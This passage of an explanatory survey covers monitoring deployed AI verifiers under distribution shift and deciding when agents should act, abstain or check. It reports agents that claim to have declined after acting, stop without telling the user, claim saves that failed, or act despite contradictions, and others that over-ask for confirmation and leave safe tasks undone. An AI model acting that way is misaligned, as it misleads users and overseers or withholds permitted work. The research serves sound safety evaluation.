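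The method assumes that errors and low confidence rise together, so it fails when the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose a fifth of the replies promise a refund after 45 days, and the judge approves them with a confidence of 0.95. When the shop shortens the refund period to 30 days, all of these verdicts become wrong, but the confidence scores stay the same. The share below 0.62 is still 10%, so the method still estimates an error of 10% when at least 20% of the verdicts are wrong. The method also estimates the error for only one batch of data, and it does not limit false alarms if the operator repeats it every day.

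### Training a model to predict the errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas by replacing the audits with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. They flag every case whose predicted error is above a cut-off, rather than relying on the size of the predicted errors. They choose the cut-off using labelled source data, to catch as many true errors as possible while keeping false positives to at most a fifth of the flagged cases.

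Suppose that, of all source cases, the error predictor flags 8% that the judge got wrong and 2% that it got right. If the flagged share rises from 10% to 25% in use, the method subtracts the 2% to get a lower bound of 23% on the judge's current error rate. After allowing for sampling error, it raises an alarm if this bound exceeds the judge's error rate on source cases. The more sensitive version, used in the main experiments, compares the bound with the 8% of source cases that were flagged and that the judge got wrong.

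The subtraction is valid only if flagged cases with correct verdicts do not become more common than they were in the source. If customers started writing in a language that the judge handles well but the error predictor does not, the monitor could raise a false alarm. Even when the assumption holds, the subtraction protects only against false alarms, not missed errors. After the change in the refund period, the predictor would flag the same cases as before, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

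Error predictors can be useful without being accurate. In tests on tabular data such as house prices and health records, they explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, yet flagged 40% to 90% of the large errors. Across thousands of artificial shifts, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

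Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained income classifiers on 2014 US census data from individual states and applied them to other states and to data up to 2018, with each shift beginning at case 3,300. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average at about case 3,727, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. An operator could therefore largely trust an alarm from this monitor, but the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

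### Correcting a model's labels with a few real ones

A stronger model can also do the audits, with people checking a small share of its work. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of label in one estimate:

error = η × (error rate on unlabelled cases, according to the model) + (true error rate on labelled cases) − η × (error rate on the same labelled cases, according to the model).

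The weight η sets how much the estimate depends on the model. Suppose η is 1 and a stronger model finds that the judge is wrong on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 audited cases, people find 20 errors and the stronger model finds 11. The estimate is 12% + 20% − 11% = 21%.

The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the stronger model is, because the model's error rate is added once and subtracted once, and both samples come from the same traffic. The method therefore needs no assumption about the shift, but it needs some true labels at every step.

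The stronger model affects the precision of the estimate. The experiments used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. With that design, if the model reports errors about as often as they occur and η is 1, its labels reduce the variance only when their correlation with the true ones is above about 0.53. Using the model's labels also means that a single step's estimate can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η instead of between 0 and 1, and the confidence bound has to allow for the wider range. A weak labelling model can therefore delay the alarm. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues set η from earlier data, so that a less informative model gets less weight.

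In the experiment with language models, the monitored system was a small model that answered multiple-choice and other factual questions. From step 200, it received harder questions. Its average error since the start passed the limit at about step 280. A monitor that used only the true labels raised the alarm at about step 530. The table shows how much earlier the combined method raised it with different labelling models, averaged over many runs.

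| Labelling model | Alarm with η fixed at 1 | Alarm with η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the best labelling model, the delay between the error passing the limit and the alarm fell from about 250 steps to 170, which saved 80 true labels. With the weakest labelling model and a fixed η, the delay hardly changed. On images with gradually increasing noise, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels raised it at about step 800. A method without any labels never raised it.

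These delays are long compared with the 20 audits in the betting example, even though the experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. This is partly because the monitor tracks the average since the start and must also allow for uncertainty about the source error.

### Adjusting the prediction sets after every case

An alarm tells the operator to step in, but some methods change the verifier's threshold by themselves. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction sets. Split conformal prediction uses a fixed miss rate α to pick its threshold. The adaptive method uses a working value αₜ and updates it after every case:

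αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct verdict and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working value by 0.009, which makes later sets larger. Each set that contains the correct verdict raises it by 0.001. The two movements balance when one set in ten misses.

This method keeps the long-run miss rate near 10% under any shift, including a conditional one. After T cases with M misses, the working value has moved from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.01 × (0.1T − M). Each miss lowers the value by 0.009, and once it is negative the method returns both verdicts and cannot miss, so the value never falls below −0.009. Rearranging gives M ≤ 0.1T + 10.9, so the number of misses never exceeds the intended 10% of cases by more than about 11.

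Like CS-WCP, the method can reach its coverage target by returning both verdicts more often, so it does not control the selective error. Its feedback also takes a lot of work to collect, because someone has to find out whether the verdict was right whenever the method returns only one rather than both.

### Certifying thresholds with bets

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) aim to limit the selective error directly. They consider an organization, such as a hospital, that runs its own language model and releases an answer only if a confidence score passes a threshold. The score is based on how many of five sampled answers agree. A fixed rule, such as a comparison with an answer key, later determines whether the answer was right. The hospital wants the selective error, which is the share of wrong answers among those it releases, to stay below a limit at all times.

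The method reverses the earlier bet. For each of 15 candidate thresholds, it bets that the answers passing the threshold are wrong less often than the limit allows. With a limit of 20% and a suitable stake, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a wrong one by 0.6. At an error rate of exactly 20%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1. If the method permits a 10% chance of certifying any unsafe threshold and divides it equally among the 15, a threshold is certified when its wealth reaches 150. That takes 53 correct answers in a row, or about 144 answers if 10% are wrong. The method uses the most permissive certified threshold and releases no answers until it has certified one.

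Khosravi and Huo tested this on 16 settings with ten runs each. Twelve used medical exam questions from MedQA, with error limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, and four used GSM8K with a limit of 5%. Most settings simulated a shift by rearranging the questions by confidence score, for example with easy questions first and hard ones later. Three MedQA settings had no shift. The table compares the method with three that keep a fixed threshold after calibration, with adaptive conformal inference, and with releasing everything. A setting counts as broken if the running error exceeded the limit in at least one run.

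| Method | Settings with the limit broken | Settings with nothing released | Settings with some answers released and the limit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Fixed threshold, conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Fixed threshold, learn then test | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Fixed threshold, conformal factuality | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 | 1 |
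| Release everything | 16 | 0 | 0 |

On the shifted MedQA streams with a 20% error limit, two of the fixed thresholds exceeded the limit in every run. Their error reached 31.8%, about the same as releasing every answer, presumably because they had been set on easy questions and then let almost everything through. The third fixed threshold also exceeded the 5% limit in every run on two of the GSM8K streams, with an error of 14.6% on one of them. Adaptive conformal inference did badly partly because the test measured the error among released answers at every moment, which the method does not guarantee to control.

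Khosravi and Huo's method stayed within every limit, but it released no answers in nine of the 16 settings, although the abstract describes it as releasing answers in all of them. Most of these refusals probably had little to do with the shift. In the main tests without a shift, the method also released nothing on MedQA at limits of 5% and 10%, because the model got 31.5% of the questions wrong and its confidence could not be used to pick out a safe enough group of answers.

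The shifted streams are also a mild test of this method. They reorder the same questions by the score the method uses to decide what to release, so when the hard questions arrive, most have low scores and the method holds them back. Confident errors like the one in the refund example never become more common. In the basic version of the method, a certificate is permanent, and the proof assumes that a threshold that is safe now will stay safe. If a clinical guideline changed and the model confidently gave the old answer, the method would keep releasing it.

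A second version withdraws all certificates on a schedule, typically every 1,000 to 2,000 cases, and then needs about 100 to 400 cases to certify a threshold again. Until the next restart, it could release the outdated answers too. An operator could run the betting alarm on the released answers at the same time, since the check results are already available.

Even when its assumptions hold, the method guarantees only that the running error will not exceed the limit by more than a margin, which shrinks as the method releases more answers. In one experiment, the limit was 40% and a model kept training on mathematics problems while in use. The running error reached 57.7% in at least one run, but the paper does not count this as a violation because it allows for the margin.

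This method needs more feedback than any other in this section because it has to check every answer, including those that the system withholds. Without results for withheld answers, it cannot certify a more permissive threshold. Checking every answer takes little effort when a program does it, but not when a person does. Khosravi and Huo therefore used mathematics problems to test a version that checks only a random sample of answers, again with a 40% limit on the error. When they checked a tenth of the answers instead of all of them, the first certificate came after about 705 cases instead of 70. The error exceeded the limit in six of 20 runs instead of one, though the average error stayed well below it.

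## Agents that must decide whether to act on a verdict

The methods so far mostly apply one error limit to every verdict. A single limit suits answers better than actions, because some wrong actions can do far more harm than others. Suppose a shop's agent ships orders to stored addresses, and a verifier can check whether an address is still correct. If the address is wrong, the shop might lose a $5 catalogue or a $1,000 camera, so a favourable verdict that is reliable enough for shipping the catalogue may not be reliable enough for shipping the camera.

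*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for whether an agent should act, abstain or spend resources on a check first. The rule also shows how much a verdict is worth at a given accuracy.

### Two limits on the stakes

Let p be the probability that the agent's premise is false, here that the address is wrong. Acting on a false premise incurs a loss of θ, abstaining incurs a loss of κ, and the stakes are the ratio s = θ/κ. Without a check, acting has an expected loss of pθ, which is smaller than κ when s is below 1/p, so the agent should act below that limit. At p = 0.2, the limit is 5.

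Now suppose a verifier gives the right verdict with probability r, whether the premise is true or false. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the premise is false after a favourable verdict is

p₊ = p(1 − r) / ((1 − p)r + p(1 − r)),

and after an unfavourable verdict it is

p₋ = pr / ((1 − p)(1 − r) + pr).

A check can change the decision only if the agent would act after a favourable verdict and abstain after an unfavourable one, which requires

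1/p₋ < s < 1/p₊.

At r = 0.9, the verifier approves 72 of 80 correct addresses and 2 of 20 wrong ones. About 2.7% of the approved addresses and 69% of the rejected ones are wrong, so the limits are 1.4 and 37. If abstaining costs $10, a check can be useful for parcels worth $14 to $370. The catalogue is worth less than that, so the agent should ship it unchecked. Shipping the camera has an expected loss of $27 even after an approval, which is more than the $10 cost of abstaining, so the agent should abstain without asking for a verdict.

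At r = 0.6, the verifier approves 48 correct addresses and 8 wrong ones. The limits narrow to 3.7 and 7, which correspond to parcel values of $37 and $70.

The table shows how much a free check saves on average, as a share of the cost of abstaining.

| Stakes | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
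| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Suppose a verdict is wrong with probability p, acting on a wrong verdict loses s times as much as abstaining, and a check on the verdict is right with probability r. The check is most useful at s = 1/p, where acting and abstaining have the same expected loss without it. There it reduces the expected loss by (1 − p)(2r − 1) times the loss from abstaining. If running the check loses a fifth as much as abstaining, then at p = 0.2 and r = 0.9 it is worth running only when s is between 2.6 and 27. At r = 0.6 it is never worth running.

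Two checks can be useful together even when neither is useful alone. At stakes of 50, one favourable verdict at r = 0.9 is not enough. Two favourable verdicts with independent errors would raise the upper limit to 325, but the same verifier asked twice would probably repeat its mistakes.

Overall accuracy can also mislead, because the upper limit depends on how many wrong premises the verifier approves. A verifier that approves all 80 correct addresses and 10 of the 20 wrong ones is also right 90% of the time. But 11% of its approvals are wrong, so its upper limit is 9 instead of 37.

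### When the verifier's accuracy is uncertain

The rule treats r as known, which is doubtful in a new environment. Suppose the shop expands to another country, where the verifier's accuracy is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6. The stakes are 10, the check is free and there are 1,000 orders. The agent could handle the uncertainty in three ways:

- It could use the average accuracy, 0.75. The upper limit is then 13, so the agent ships whenever the verdict is favourable.
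- It could use the lower bound, 0.6. The upper limit is then 7, so the agent abstains on every order.
- It could first have people establish the truth for 20 addresses, at a cost of one abstention each. It then relies on the verifier if at least 16 of its 20 verdicts were right, and otherwise abstains.

The table gives the expected total cost, with the cost of one abstention as the unit.

| Method | If accuracy is 0.9 | If accuracy is 0.6 | Average |
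|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 460 | 1,240 | 850 |
| Lower bound | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Buy 20 labels first | 503 | 1,032 | 768 |

Without labels, deciding by the average accuracy gives the lowest expected cost, because the expected cost of following the verifier is linear in r. But all 1,000 orders share the same unknown accuracy, so an error in the assumed accuracy doesn't average out across them. If the accuracy is 0.6, following the verifier costs 240 more than never shipping. Using the lower bound avoids that loss but gives up a saving of 540 if the accuracy is 0.9.

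With twenty labels, an operator makes the wrong choice about 5% of the time, and the labels pay for themselves after about 200 orders. A stricter operator could require a 95% lower confidence bound on accuracy, calculated as in Balaji's certificates. At stakes of 10, that bound must exceed 0.69, which requires at least 18 correct verdicts out of 20. A verifier with a true accuracy of 0.9 would fail this test about a third of the time.

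### The rule in simulated phones and apps

Wang and colleagues built the rule into a gate that reviews an agent's proposed actions. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated phone on which an agent sends messages and changes settings, after making some of the agent's stored facts out of date. The main results leave out the 6% of cases in which the agent had misunderstood the request or proposed the wrong action from the start. In the rest, an agent that always acted did harm 66.7% of the time, while the gate let through every safe proposal and no harmful one. With the omitted cases included, 7.0% ended in harm with the gate, compared with 68.8% when the agent always acted. The gate also spent 34% less on checks than a version that chose all its checks in advance.

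These results depended on a good estimate of p. When Wang and colleagues used the agent's raw confidence instead of calibrated probabilities, 65.8% of cases ended in harm. The simulation also gave the gate each verifier's reliability, r, so it did not test what happens when r is unknown.

Looking two checks ahead helped substantially. In one configuration, a gate that considered only one check at a time let through 17% of safe actions, while a gate that could plan a pair of checks let through all of them.

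The gate checked more cases as the loss from a mistake rose, but it checked too few at the medium level. When the researchers varied only this loss, the gate checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. No high-loss case ended in harm, but 64.2% of medium-loss cases ended in an action that counted as harmful.

A simplified gate did less well in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, even after recalibration there. It reduced harmful actions from 19.0% of cases to 7.9%, but let through only 71% of safe actions. Task completion fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

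### Verifiers that inspect the application

An agent may report that it has saved a file when the save failed, and a screenshot may not show the difference. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that looks for evidence in the application itself. It lists what the task requires, then reads files, databases or the screen to check each item. The agent's claim of success does not count as evidence. The verifier can confirm a requirement from one reliable reading of stored data, but it needs two separate checks to reject one. If the evidence does not settle whether a requirement was met, the verifier usually gives no verdict.

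In one case, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three. Two simpler verifiers accepted the result, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

The table shows its results on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). The last column applies the rule to the error rate among its "success" verdicts.

| Environment | Share decided | Accuracy when decided | Wrong "success" verdicts | Upper limit on stakes |
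|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 82% | 95.1% | 9.4% | 11 |
| OSWorld | 78% | 88.7% | 19.7% | 5.1 |
| ScienceBoard | 70% | 91.6% | 22.6% | 4.4 |

Suppose an agent copies a folder and will delete the original if the verifier reports success. On AndroidWorld, that verdict would justify deletion only if losing the folder would be less than 11 times as bad as keeping the original. On ScienceBoard, the limit is 4.4 times, even though the verifier approved a smaller share of failed attempts there. The limit is lower because the agent failed 76% of the ScienceBoard tasks, so a larger share of the approvals were mistakes. Accuracy among decided cases would not show this, because it also counts correct "failure" verdicts.

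A judge given only the final screenshot returned a verdict on every case and was right 72% to 78% of the time. VeriCUA's accuracy on the cases it decided isn't directly comparable, because it could abstain on hard ones. When Sun and colleagues counted its abstentions as "failure" verdicts, it was still right 80% to 91% of the time.

Access to stored data let the verifier VeriCUA decide more cases but did not change the number of false approvals. On AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of cases when it could inspect only the interface and 82% when it could also read files and databases, with three false approvals either way. This test seems to have covered only 74 attempts. VeriCUA took about 97 seconds per attempt, compared with 60 for a model-written program checking the same task.

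According to Sun and colleagues, about 18 of the verifier's 28 apparent false approvals on OSWorld were attempts that the official checker had wrongly marked as failures. Correcting those labels would raise the upper limit from 5 to about 14. Anyone who buys labels to estimate a verifier's accuracy therefore has to check them too.

An unrelated verifier from the same month is also called *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It uses a small judge trained to decide what to check and when to stop, while a second model operates the application. Training gives the highest reward for a correct verdict reached without any checks and the lowest for reaching no verdict. The judge therefore learns to check less, but it has little reason to abstain.

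The judge was trained only on OSWorld, then tested on mobile and web tasks as well. Its verdicts matched the reference labels 74.1% of the time on average, compared with 68% to 70% for untrained judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4. On OSWorld, it and GPT-5.4 both scored about 82%, so its lead over GPT-5.4 came from the mobile and web tasks.

Even so, its accuracy fell to 77.5% on the mobile tasks and 62.8% on the web tasks. If its errors were symmetric and p were 0.2, the upper limit on the stakes would be 19 on OSWorld but below 8 on the web tasks. The drop from 0.9 to 0.6 in the shop example is therefore only somewhat larger than one researchers have measured.

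### Whether agents know when not to act

A good verdict helps only if the agent uses it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair contains one task the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it should decline because of, for example, a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

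The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. The hardest reason for abstaining to recognize was conflicting evidence, with 28% of pairs right, and the easiest was missing tools, with 67%.

The stakes had little effect on how often the models abstained correctly. The rate was 58.5% on tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, and 61.8% on tasks that only required a report. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the task, the agent had already encountered that reason and continued anyway, so more information would not have prevented these failures.

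Some agents also stopped too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions were contradictory. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it carried out the action and then claimed to have declined. In another 17.8%, it took no action but didn't tell the user that it had stopped.

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) improves abstention without retraining the model, by changing its harness, meaning the instructions, tools and control program around it. An automated process finds tasks on which the agent fails, revises the harness, then creates new tasks aimed at the remaining weaknesses. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 60 new pairs of possible and impossible tasks.

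| Harness | Impossible tasks declined | Possible tasks completed | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| Original with an instruction to abstain | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Revised on the original harness's failures only | 78.3% | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| HERA | 83.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

The plain instruction made the agent decline more tasks of both kinds. HERA improved both results, but repeatedly creating tasks from new failures may not be necessary. A version that used only the original harness's failures got two more pairs right, a difference easily explained by chance.

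The final harness also raised the share of impossible tasks that 19 other models declined, by 15.3 percentage points on average, but it roughly doubled the typical cost of running them. The test covered new subject areas, but the same kind of automated process created the training and test tasks, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the harness handles reasons to abstain that this process would not produce.

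### Instructions and enforced checkpoints

A developer can also stop an agent from outside. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) compare instructions with checkpoints that run before a tool call and can block it. One checkpoint looks for missing details, another checks the state of the system, and a third uses a separate model to check whether the user has approved the action.

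They tested seven models on 144 simulated scenarios in staff administration and server management. In the 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent should have stopped, for example because the user asked for a bonus for "Sarah" and the company had two employees with that name. In the 24 safe ones, the user had given the missing detail or approval. Each table cell gives the share of hazardous scenarios blocked, then the share of safe ones completed.

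| Model | No safety instructions | Instructions only | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% and 79% | 83% and 4% | 90% and 92% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68% and 71% | 78% and 79% | 90% and 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% and 92% | 63% and 83% | 88% and 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% and 29% | 76% and 8% | 90% and 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% and 46% | 82% and 63% | 91% and 92% |

Instructions alone had unpredictable effects. GPT-4o blocked more hazardous actions but completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more safe tasks than it did without instructions. Every model blocked hazardous actions most often with checkpoints. All but Llama also completed the most safe tasks with checkpoints; Llama completed fewer than it did without safety instructions.

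The comparison probably exaggerates how much the checkpoints helped with safe tasks, because the agents with checkpoints were also told to proceed if the user had already approved the action. Under instructions alone, GPT-4o and the Claude models failed mainly because they kept asking for confirmation, which the added instruction addresses. A fair test would give the same instruction to the agents without checkpoints.

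The share of hazardous scenarios that the checkpoints blocked may understate safety. The researchers attribute the remaining 9% to 13% to agents that declined before calling any tool, so there was nothing to block.

### The cost of asking people

The main objection to abstention is that it leaves legitimate work undone and can overload the people who have to step in. Averaged over the seven models, checkpoints blocked about 90% of hazardous scenarios but also left 17% of the safe ones incomplete. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 daily requests were hazardous and each interruption went to a person, people would receive about 188 requests, only 18 of which needed to be stopped. Routine requests would probably cause fewer interruptions, because the safe scenarios were deliberately similar to the hazardous ones.

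A reviewer who finds nothing wrong nine times out of ten may start approving requests by habit. The reviewer is also a verifier, so the same rule applies. If overload lowered the reviewer's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.6, the upper limit in the shop example would fall from 37 to 7. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian did not measure how people respond to the extra requests.

They propose to reduce the burden by making each interruption specific. The agent would ask only for the missing detail, or run one limited check, and pass the case to a person only if that fails. Developers could also require approval only for certain tools, or adjust how explicit the user's approval must be. These remedies are plausible, but the main results cover only one setting of the model that judges approval, so they don't show how much a different setting would help.

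The decision rule can account for reviewers' workload through κ, the cost of abstaining. If a backlog raises κ from $10 to $40, the stakes of a $200 parcel fall from 20 to 5, and shipping it unchecked becomes as good as abstaining. On its own, this would make the agent less careful whenever reviewers were busy. The gate in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* therefore also requires the estimated chance of serious harm to be at most 5% before it acts. In the shop example, a favourable verdict at r = 0.9 meets this limit because it leaves a 2.7% chance of a wrong address. A favourable verdict at r = 0.6 leaves a 14% chance, so it could not justify shipping however long the backlog.

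The rule also shows which cases reviewers should see first. Suppose a reviewer is right 99% of the time, abstaining costs $10 and no other check is available. A review then saves the shop about $1.90 on a $20 parcel, $7.80 on a $50 parcel and $5.90 on the $1,000 camera. If each review costs $3 in staff time, the agent should ship the $20 parcel without review and send the other two to the reviewer.
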